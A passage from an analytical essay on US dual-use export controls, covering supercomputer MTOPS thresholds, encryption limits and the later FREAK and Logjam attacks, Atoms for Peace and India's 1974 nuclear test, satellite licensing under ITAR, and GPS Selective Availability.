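The president's reports mostly dealt with supply. The August 2000 report justified raising the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS on the grounds that the industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. GAO found that the report covered 22 military uses, although a 1998 study that the Defense Department relied on had identified 172 at or below the new threshold. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range newly released for civilian buyers. The president's report said that most tier 2 and tier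 3 countries were unlikely to put such computers to military use, but the 1998 study could not establish which countries were able to do so.

The increase to 190,000 followed a letter of August 2001 from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture sales if the threshold stayed the same. The president's report of December 2001 named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten, and in May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for it. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

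Commerce could have checked the forecast with a foreign availability assessment. Its officials first said they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials later said the department lacked the resources. Commerce did look at the manufacturers' websites, but GAO found little in the department's files beyond what the coalition's letter contained.

The rest of the justification was also weak. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs, but the president's report said little about which of those uses required computers between the old and new thresholds. It argued that the machines would be of little value to countries without the experience to use them, but did not discuss China and Russia, which earlier presidential reports had described as having that experience. Defense officials told GAO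 that the new threshold was based on the market and the limits of control, not on military uses. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature.

Commerce rejected this, saying that the administration had consulted all the relevant agencies and its Wassenaar partners and had analysed the world market, but it did not produce the analysis when GAO asked for it. The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps but denied that they mattered, because advances in linking computers together had made it impossible to control computing power effectively. GAO suggested that Congress insist on full compliance with the law before any further change. In June 2006 GAO found that another presidential report, from that February, again failed to address all three requirements, and it closed its suggestion as not implemented.

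### How clustering undid the measure

The State Department was referring to clusters, which are sets of ordinary computers that a network and coordinating software turn into a single system. The software was already free on the internet in the mid-1990s. Each machine in a cluster could be well below the threshold, so the exporter needed no licence for any of them, and there was no approved way to calculate an MTOPS rating for the whole cluster. If one simply adds the ratings, 69 of the Pentium II computers mentioned above reach 28,000 MTOPS.

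Adding up the performance of the computers in a cluster overstates what the cluster can do. Some problems split into parts that separate computers can solve without exchanging data, such as trying every possible key to a coded message, and a cluster handles these very well. In other problems, including weather prediction, every part constantly needs results from its neighbours. The networks of the time were 10 to 100 times worse at carrying data between computers than the connections inside an integrated machine, so the processors spent much of their time waiting. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was also harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling by hand.

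Even so, by 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of August 2000. GAO concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure.

This seems to conflict with GAO's criticism of the 2002 decision. If China could already assemble 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, a threshold of 28,000 was protecting little. GAO argued in 2002 that clusters were not equivalent to integrated machines, citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis. Both statements can be true, because clusters can substitute for integrated machines on some problems but not others. But that means a single number is not enough to determine whether a country has a substitute. The 70,000 figure alone would also not have supported a threshold of 190,000, though clusters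 had probably grown by 2002.

Besides its problems with clusters, MTOPS ignored memory. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA test in which more than half of a set of scientific programs were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations. MTOPS also could not reflect what the user already knew. Nuclear designers need data from test explosions to make their simulations realistic, so the same computer can be more useful to a country that has such data. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, the Energy Department judged that both countries might make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

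Officials kept using MTOPS long after government and industry had lost confidence in it. Commerce said in 2002 that replacing or abolishing it would require a change in the law. A Commerce advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none solved the problem of clusters. In their 1998 follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*) still considered hardware controls viable, but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly difficult to identify uses that strongly satisfied all three premises.

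### Evidence of harm

A government can give bad reasons for a decision that turns out to be harmless. In the clearest known case of damage, Russian weapons designers got better computers through violations of the 1996 rules, years before the large increases in the threshold. The effect on Russia's weapons is uncertain even in that case. The Energy Department thought computers would add less to the Russian programme than to the Chinese one, because Russia had so much test data of its own. In 1998, GAO asked agencies whether any hostile country had illegally upgraded an American computer, and they provided no evidence that one had.

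The evidence on the later increases consists mainly of warnings. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. Another government assessment that year warned that simulation could replace some of the factories and live tests that American intelligence used to recognise a weapons programme. These warnings were reasons for caution, and GAO was right that the president's report should have addressed them, but they do not show that China built anything because of the higher threshold. The absence of documented harm is also weak evidence that none occurred, because so few inspections took place and a weapons laboratory has no reason to publish that a computer helped it.

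In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China. If it would have kept approving applications at that rate, ending the licence requirement released few computers that the government would otherwise have stopped. The government did give up the conditions attached to each licence, and perhaps some deterrence, because companies may not have applied for sales they expected it to refuse.

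The same figures weaken the commercial case for acting in January 2002. The market was small, at 16 applications a year, and Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India in 2001. Waiting another year would therefore have cost American companies little. The other Wassenaar members still had their thresholds at 28,000, and State Department officials expected that raising the American threshold alone would make agreement on other controls harder.

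The industry's general argument, that proof of foreign availability comes too late, was stronger than its forecast. Its supporters most often cited Cray's 1990 application to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had built its own machine, the Param, and it later sold Param computers in Europe and Canada. Supporters of controls argued from the same case that the refusal had delayed India's weapons work by several years and that American firms had lost no sale to a foreign competitor. Both accounts are plausible, and which is right depends on what India would have done with the Cray, which nobody established.

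If officials have to act on a forecast, they can at least make the decision conditional on it coming true. The administration could have announced the 190,000 threshold in January 2002 and let it take effect once, say, three of the ten named companies had shipped a 32-processor server. Exporters would have known what to expect, and officials would have learned by May that the predicted supply had not arrived.

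## Encryption: keeping a control after strong products were available abroad

The United States limited exports of strong encryption until January 2000, years after foreign companies had started to sell it. The case for the limits depended on which foreign messages American intelligence could read, so nobody outside the government could check it the way auditors could check the forecast behind the 2002 computer threshold, by contacting manufacturers. One of the harms caused by the limits became known only in 2015.

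### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption abroad makes some of them unreadable. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, gives two purposes for the export controls. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some access whatever they did. The second was to let the government watch and influence the market. A company that needed permission to export a product had to show officials how it worked.

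Most encryption was on the Munitions List, which the State Department runs, and not on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The two lists had very different rules:

| | Munitions List (State) | Dual-use list (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | State may ignore it | Commerce must consider it |
| Review of listed items | None required | Periodic |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
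| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

An encryption company therefore could not force a decision by showing that foreigners sold a comparable product. Altman and McGlone, two export lawyers, write in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence and which should get one. State sometimes refused for its own reasons. It delayed an American bank's request to use encryption at a branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

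No law limited the encryption Americans could buy at home, but until 1983 every encryption export needed an individual licence. The government then added exceptions. Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and products that only checked identities or detected tampering moved to Commerce Department control. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get a licence for strong products for their own use. In 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, ordinary mass-market software also moved to Commerce if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

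### What a 40-bit key protected

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker with no better method can try them all, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government issued for civilian use in 1977, uses a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values.

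In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching slightly more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. Trying every 56-bit key at that speed would take about 2,700 years.

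That figure overstates how safe DES was, because computers get faster and a rich attacker can buy thousands of them. The National Research Council assumed that computer speeds double every 18 months, so a key of any fixed length loses one bit of protection in that time. An export limit set in bits therefore becomes stricter in practice if nobody raises it. The Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. It considered DES good enough for most commercial purposes for another decade. But according to Altman and McGlone, a panel of cryptographers and computer scientists had recently called 56-bit keys increasingly inadequate and recommended at least 90 bits.

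### Whether foreign products were real substitutes

Opponents of the controls most often cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a company whose president had testified to Congress on the subject. By March 1996 the company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, and it described the foreign products as comparable in quality. But it had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures.

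The National Research Council read some of the brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one came with a vendor-supplied "super-password". American products were not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open the protected files of four of eight popular American programs.

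The foreign products were also mostly stand-alone tools, which the user had to find, install and remember to run. A January 1996 market study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. The survey and this study can both be right. A state or a careful criminal could get strong encryption abroad or from the internet, and the major powers designed their own, but a business that used whatever encryption came with its software got the weak American version.

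The control therefore did little to stop the adversaries that mattered most, though it had a considerable effect on people who were not trying to evade it. Intelligence agencies were also interested in some of these people, which helps to explain two cases that looked absurd to outsiders. From 1993 federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann, the author of the free e-mail encryption program PGP, because somebody had posted it on the internet. They closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The State Department also let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing the source code of encryption programs but not a floppy disk with the same code. The National Research Council explained that two copies of a good program abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be. Users of the book had to type in the code, which was an extra obstacle and could introduce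 mistakes. The council's committee still thought the regime looked "manifestly ridiculous" when officials pushed it to such extremes.

### From the 1996 report to the 2000 rules

In its May 1996 report, the committee recommended that the government relax the controls progressively but not abolish them. It proposed that products with 56-bit DES be easy to export and that the government raise this limit periodically as technology advanced. In return, vendors would give the government their source code and technical help in confidence. Sharing the code would not weaken a well-designed system, because its security depends on the user's key and not on a secret design.

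The National Research Council based this partly on intelligence interests. If foreign customers could not buy DES from American companies, they might turn to foreign products with even stronger encryption, which the NSA would know less about. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt and let them see the effects of the first relaxation before making another.

In October 1996, the Clinton administration announced that it would accept the 56-bit level for companies that committed to developing "key recovery", a system that would let a government agency obtain the key to a particular message in appropriate circumstances. These companies could export 56-bit products for two years from January 1997. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

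The idea had failed before. In 1993 the White House had proposed the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls with keys the government could recover, and almost all the written comments on it were hostile. The new version divided the industry. IBM, Apple and others formed a coalition to develop key recovery, while makers of voice products rejected it. Altman and McGlone asked whether a French company would accept software that could give an American body access to its keys.

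At the end of 1996 the administration also moved commercial encryption from the State Department to Commerce. The two lawyers expected the move alone to change little. The NSA kept its influence, and the Justice Department and the FBI joined the review of licences for the first time, although their main interest was crime inside the United States. Exporters did not gain the main advantage of the dual-use list, because the transferred products were excluded from the foreign availability procedure.

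Two lawsuits challenged the controls. Karn sued over his floppy disk and lost in March 1996, when a federal judge in Washington held that courts could not review the State Department's decision and that the rule did not violate Karn's right to free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written. In April 1996 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his case and held that source code counts as speech, a question the judge in Karn's case had declined to decide. That ruling threatened the controls because a licensing system for speech is much harder to defend than one for machine tools.

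The large change came in January 2000, when companies were allowed to export any encryption product to businesses, individuals and other non-government users without a licence (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*, 2000). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) also let them sell retail products to government customers.

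Legally this was a licence exception, so the products stayed on the control list and exporters still had to report sales, though under simpler rules. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped a 30-day waiting period and the distinction between government and other customers, but only for the European Union and eight other countries. The rules still required reports and submissions ten years later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) revised those requirements again.

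If the committee was right, the export limit should already have been raised to 56 bits by May 1996. Companies that promised key recovery waited about seven months for that change, and the rest waited longer. The report does not show that free export of much stronger products was also overdue, because the committee wanted vendors to prevent users from applying DES several times for more protection. The 2000 rules went well beyond its advice on this point.

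### Lost sales and weaker products at home

Almost all the estimates of lost business came from trade groups whose members wanted to export. The Software Publishers Association and the Business Software Alliance represented software companies, and the Computer Systems Policy Project represented the chief executives of twelve computer makers, including IBM and Apple.

| Who supplied the figure | Amount | What it counts |
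|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, from another group's survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Yearly revenue at risk by 2000, encryption products |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Revenue at risk by 2000, computer systems sold with them |

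Revenue at risk may never be lost, and security officials thought the industry's claims of lost sales were considerably overstated. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year, roughly the sales of dedicated security products. Sales lost to export controls are hard to identify because a foreign customer who never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding either the licensing delay or the price. And if a customer rejects an office program because its encryption is weak, it is unclear whether to count the value of the encryption or of the whole program.

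There were also early signs that development was moving abroad. RSA Data Security, the leading American supplier of encryption software, announced in February 1996 that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software. Altman and McGlone add that the British-based Apache Group advertised the 128-bit encryption in its server software as something American companies could not match. These announcements served the companies' own interests and do not show how much work moved.

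The harm to American users was probably more serious. Maintaining two versions of a product is expensive, so companies often sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape offered a strong browser in shops and a 40-bit one as a download, and most Americans took the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that users could replace but often would not. Most sites distributing Kerberos removed all its encryption code to comply with the rules, which made the program less useful for its main purpose, checking users' identities.

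One multinational company told the committee about a break-in at its customer support office in China. The intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that harder. A Chinese company owned the site, so the usual exception for American-controlled firms did not easily cover it.

### FREAK and Logjam

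Browsers and websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, they choose an encryption method that both support. To comply with the export rules, early versions of the protocol included deliberately weak "export" methods, in which the numbers used to agree on a key had at most 512 bits. Such public-key numbers have to be much longer than the keys discussed above to give the same protection. After the rules changed, many servers kept supporting these methods so that old software would still work.

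On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between a user and a website asks the server for the export method. Because of bugs, many browsers accept the weak key even though they never asked for one. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or change the traffic. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) pointed out that the attacker does not have to break the key quickly, because generating keys takes effort and servers tend to reuse them. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the NSA and the FBI's tip line.

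Logjam, made public that May, exploits a flaw in the protocol itself. A server signs its half of the key exchange, but the signed part does not state which method the server has chosen. An attacker can therefore request the export method and pass the weak numbers to the browser as if they belonged to an ordinary connection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019) describes how the researchers made this attack practical. Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on a large prime number, and 92 percent of the affected popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

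The following shares of web servers were vulnerable:

| Web servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All servers offering encrypted connections | 26.3% | – |

The FREAK figures come from daily internet scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) also found that 14.8 percent of mail servers using one common form of encryption were vulnerable to Logjam.

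The 36.7 percent figure needs some caution. Cryptography Engineering gave a range of 5.2 to 36.7 percent and noted that most of the sites seemed to belong to content delivery networks, which host copies of other people's sites. A few such companies could fix many servers at once, and by about 10 March the share had fallen to 6.5 percent. Among the most popular domains, it had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

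These numbers count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not actual thefts. Export policy was not the only cause, since programmers wrote the browser bugs and administrators left obsolete methods switched on for fifteen years. Still, neither attack would have been possible in this form without the weak methods. Adrian and colleagues observe that the key sizes were originally meant to be breakable only by the NSA, and that two decades of better algorithms and computers made them breakable by many others. Unlike a control that only refuses access, this one left weakened products on other people's servers. The government could lift the restriction in a day, but it had no way to remove those products.

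### What the controls may have gained

The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, few foreign rivals offered built-in encryption, and much of the traffic intercepted abroad was still unencrypted. The FBI told the committee that the controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption in the United States too. The bureau saw this as helping investigators, but it also left American companies and citizens less protected against spies and thieves.

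It is unclear how much of the slowdown the controls caused. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where anyone could legally buy it, and the National Research Council thought a general lack of interest in security was partly responsible. But the controls also weakened the products sold at home, so low use there does not show that the controls had little effect. By keeping encryption from becoming a default setting, they may have preserved years of valuable intelligence, though an outsider cannot know how many years or what the NSA learned during them.

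Later evidence suggests that the agency had other ways to read encrypted traffic. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could afford to break a commonly used 1,024-bit prime, twice the length of those in export products. That would let it read connections to about two-thirds of the servers for virtual private networks, which companies use to protect internal traffic. Leaked NSA documents are consistent with such a break but do not prove it. If it happened, the agency kept considerable access after the export limits ended, though it might have had even more if they had remained.

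The Washington Monthly, in an article sympathetic to President Clinton's decontrols, reported that even the NSA had come to agree it made no sense to "control the uncontrollable". It added that security officials had trouble documenting harm from the administration's export policies. For encryption, this is weak evidence that the policies did no harm, because the harm would consist of messages the NSA could no longer read, and the agency would be unlikely to disclose them.

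### Judging a control whose benefits are secret

The NSA knew the benefits of the controls and also advised on whether to keep them. Most of the people the controls harmed did not know it. Vendors knew more, but many would criticise the system only in confidence, because they feared unfavourable treatment of their next licence application or defence contract. The National Research Council warned that the lack of public complaint did not mean that companies supported the policy.

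The published statistics were accurate but misleading. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Vendors pointed out that they did not apply when officials had informally told them to expect a refusal, and that the official processing times left out months of negotiation over a product's design before the formal application.

To deal with secrecy, 13 of the committee's 16 members obtained security clearances. They concluded that classified details mattered in specific cases but were not essential to the general policy debate, which the public and Congress could therefore hold openly. This is good evidence that secrecy alone did not justify avoiding a review. However, readers still don't learn how large the benefit was, and they have to trust the cleared members that nothing they saw would have reversed the recommendation.

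The same difficulty would arise if a government asked an AI developer to keep a hacking capability restricted because its own agencies were using the flaws the model could find. Publishing evidence of this benefit might destroy it, but an agency can still show the evidence to cleared reviewers outside the agency on a fixed date, and let the restriction lapse if they are not persuaded. The reviewers would also need to ask defenders directly how the restriction harms them, and to protect the companies that answer.

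## Nuclear know-how, satellites and GPS: which releases could be reversed

After January 2000 the US government could still have restored the licence requirement for encryption, but it could not have recalled the programs that customers abroad had already installed. Other releases were easier or harder to reverse. In the 1950s the government published reactor science, which nobody could then withdraw. It eased export controls on communications satellites in 1996, tightened them in 1999 and eased them again in 2014. In 2000 it stopped degrading the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the US military's satellite navigation system, but kept the ability to resume.

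### Reactors and reprocessing under Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower presented Atoms for Peace, a proposal to spread the civilian benefits of nuclear energy, to the United Nations. Until then the United States had kept most of its nuclear knowledge secret, though it had sent radioactive isotopes to friendly countries for research and medicine since the late 1940s. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, treats the programme as a tool of American foreign policy, meant to win "hearts and minds" in the early Cold War. Its showpiece was a conference in Geneva in August 1955, for which the United States and other governments declassified much of their reactor science. Delegates also gave papers on reprocessing.

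Reactors and reprocessing together provide most of the steps needed to make bomb material. A reactor that runs on natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which is weapons-grade if the operators take the fuel out early. Reprocessing dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Power stations can use the same plutonium as fuel, so the technology is dual-use.

In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor modelled on one of its own, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water that lets such a reactor run on natural uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in July 1960. Indian scientists trained at American and other foreign laboratories. In 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, using a declassified process from the American weapons programme. On 18 May 1974 India exploded its first nuclear device. CIRUS had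 made most of the plutonium, according to the Nuclear Museum.

India promised Washington in 1956 that it would use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, according to the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable from the day of the test. In 1970 Washington reminded India in writing that it would not accept a nuclear explosive as a peaceful use. India nevertheless called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and Abraham and Ramana give the plutonium's origin as one reason for the label.

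### Whether the nuclear release came too early

This could be called an early error because Western governments gave India a reactor, heavy water, published chemistry and training, and India used them to make a device that it exploded less than twenty years after the Geneva conference.

Defenders of the programme can answer that sharing nuclear technology led to inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, and India later accepted the agency's inspectors at the power reactors it bought from the United States. But the plutonium came from CIRUS, and the agreements for CIRUS were made before the agency was founded in 1957. They relied on India's word.

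Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, a news report on declassified cables, describes a 1968 visit to CIRUS by Canadian experts. They saw that India had irradiated some fuel so lightly that it would yield weapons-grade plutonium. They estimated that India could make up to 12 kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs, and told American diplomats. The test six years later still surprised Washington. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* reports that policymakers had given India's programme low priority, and that an official post-mortem criticised the intelligence agencies for not following up leads.

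Tighter inspections might not have stopped India either. According to the State Department cable, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board believed in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. So the suppliers perhaps could not have gained more from access than the warning they got, which they largely wasted.

The other defence is that India could have tested a nuclear device anyway. Sarkar shows in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that France and India agreed to cooperate on reactor technology in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech. France provided technology, India provided minerals, and they jointly studied a reactor that used beryllium instead of heavy water. So the United States, Britain and Canada were not the only countries willing to help. But neither the agreement nor the joint studies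 show that France would have supplied a working reactor by 1960. Without CIRUS, India would probably have tested a device later, though nobody can say how many years later.

Publishing the science seems easier to defend than supplying the reactor. Several countries already had the science, and most countries that learned from its publication never built a bomb, so it is hard to show that keeping it secret longer would have prevented more harm than it caused. Supplying a reactor so well suited to making plutonium, with no right to inspect it, looks much more like a mistake. Canada and the United States could have insisted on inspection rights or waited for the agency to open.

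After the test, governments tightened the controls they still had. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Buyers had to accept inspections of what they bought and promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive, which closed the loophole for "peaceful" explosions. Suppliers also agreed to be cautious about selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. From 1992 they asked most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. These rules work on equipment and materials because each new plant needs more of them. They could not withdraw the Geneva papers or shut down CIRUS, which India kept running until 2010.

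### Communications satellites and the launches in China

In the 1990s, American companies often used Chinese rockets to launch satellites cheaply. The State Department licensed most of these satellite exports as munitions until March 1996, when President Clinton moved licensing of commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department (Arms Control Association, *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*). The motive was mainly commercial, but the administration also hoped to reward China with space business if it tightened its controls on missile exports.

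Launches were sensitive because China's Long March rockets and its intercontinental missiles shared boosters, so helping to find out why a rocket exploded may also help improve a missile. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology that runs to October 2003, describes how this became a scandal. In February 1996 a Long March rocket exploded with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral chaired a review committee with engineers from several companies, including its rival Hughes. The committee met in California and then Beijing, interviewed over 100 Chinese engineers and technicians without a government monitor, and produced more than 200 pages of data and analysis. It gave China a report before consulting the State Department.

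Loral said that the Chinese had found the fault, a bad solder joint, themselves and that its engineers had passed on nothing significant. The Defense Department thought the committee had very likely led China to the true cause. After October 1996 China reported 27 successful launches in a row through 2002, which one would expect whether the Americans had helped or the Chinese had fixed the rocket on their own. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003 over this and an earlier review.

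Congress blamed the looser rules, and in October 1998 Clinton signed a defence bill that returned satellites to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. But the timing does not fit the accusation well. The rocket in the earlier Hughes case failed in January 1995, more than a year before Clinton's order, and the Loral rocket failed the month before it, though Loral's review followed within weeks of the order. A licence to export a satellite also did not cover advice about the rocket, whichever department issued it. By early 1998 there was a narrower remedy as well. According to Loral, its next licence for a launch in China required a separate licence for any investigation of a failure.

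### What the return to the munitions list cost

The new rules applied to sales everywhere, although the scandal concerned China. A satellite maker now needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a Canadian customer or a London insurer. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which it prepared with the Commerce Department, compared the US share of the market before and after the change:

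| US share of | Before 1999 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (from 1994) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, high-orbit (geosynchronous) satellites only | 72% (from 1994) | 66% | 62% |

The size of the fall depends on the measure. American companies built most of the large low-orbit networks launched in the late 1990s, such as Iridium, which raised the early figures. Without the low-orbit satellites, the share of launches fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* is the source of another widely repeated figure, a fall from 83 to 50 percent, but it warns that the regulations were only one cause.

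The State Department refused fewer than 1 percent of applications between 2003 and 2006, but it took over three months on average to approve an agreement to provide technical help. In the Air Force study, firms reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because of delays. The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had ordered a satellite subject to the American rules since 1999. In 2003 Arabsat, a long-standing customer of Lockheed Martin, bought two satellites from the European firm Astrium because it feared a late delivery. The French company Alcatel began to advertise satellites free of American parts, which it could launch on Chinese rockets.

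The losses continued for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) estimated lost sales of between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012, and 257 respondents said that foreign customers had avoided American products or designed them out. One large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the rules covered them. These reports come from firms that wanted looser rules, and a company that loses a contract may prefer to blame a regulation, but the delays and many of the foreign orders were real.

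Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes that the controls caused the fall in market share. (ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are the rules for items on the munitions list.) Several of his points are strong:

- The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s sent Iridium and another American operator, Globalstar, into bankruptcy at the same time as the share fell.
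- The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually years after the order, so much of the revenue of 1996 to 1998 came from satellites that customers had ordered under the State Department's rules.
- The US share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list.
- By 2013 Alcatel's successor had given up its satellites without American parts. The State Department had found that its best-selling model contained controlled American components after all.

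The delay between order and launch also means that the decline of 1999 to 2001 mostly reflects earlier orders, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the 1999 change. The later decline came when the controls could have affected launches, but it also coincided with the bust. The recovery does not show that the controls were harmless, because the share might have been higher without them. It does refute the most pessimistic view, that the market share was "permanently lost", as William Reinsch, who had defended the Commerce Department's export policy before Congress in 1998, told Via Satellite (*Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). On Hoffner's figures, the share was already recovering by then. American firms probably lost most of their Chinese business and some orders elsewhere because of the controls, but nobody has convincingly separated that loss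 from the effects of the bust and of European governments' support for their own industry.

### The loosening of 2014

By December 2000, a few supporters of the 1998 law conceded that Congress might have gone too far, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). But Congress had written the change into law, so the president could not undo it alone. Attempts in Congress to ease it failed in 2000, 2001 and 2004.

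Congress then asked for evidence. The Departments of Defense and State responded with *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), which cost the Defense Department about $876,000. In the Department of Defense's *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls*, an official says experts assessed the risk of moving each technology on the list. They concluded that lower-performance imaging satellites and most communications satellites could go back to Commerce without harming national security, and recommended that Congress return the decision to the president. Congress changed the law, and the move took effect in November 2014.

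Congress required that the ban on sales to China and a few other countries stay, so the Commerce Department created a special category for satellites to preserve it. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible but limited its benefit, since China had been the main market for satellites without American parts. Still, the 2014 rules kept restrictions on the country that had caused the alarm and made trade with allies easier. The 1999 rules could have done the same, and it took fifteen years to correct them.

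### GPS and the degraded signal

The US military designed GPS to send a precise signal to its own forces and a less accurate one to everybody else. It did this through Selective Availability, a set of coded alterations to the signal that authorised receivers could remove. Civilian receivers gave positions that were off by about 100 metres, and the error varied unpredictably, so users could not quickly average it away. Selective Availability began on 25 March 1990, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a set of official briefing notes. The military switched it off that September for the Gulf War, in which many American soldiers carried civilian receivers, and switched it back on in July 1991.

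Civilian engineers soon found a way to correct the deliberate errors in the GPS signal. A station at a precisely surveyed point can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference to nearby receivers. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) explains that these corrections cancelled the errors for surveyors and others who needed high precision. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations. A foreign army could presumably have built one too, so by the late 1990s the errors mainly affected people who couldn't correct them or didn't need to.

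In March 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would end the practice within a decade. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) set out how:

- The armed forces would get enough time and money to prepare for operating without it.
- The Defense Department would develop other ways to prevent hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilians.
- From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue, on the advice of the Defense Secretary and other officials.

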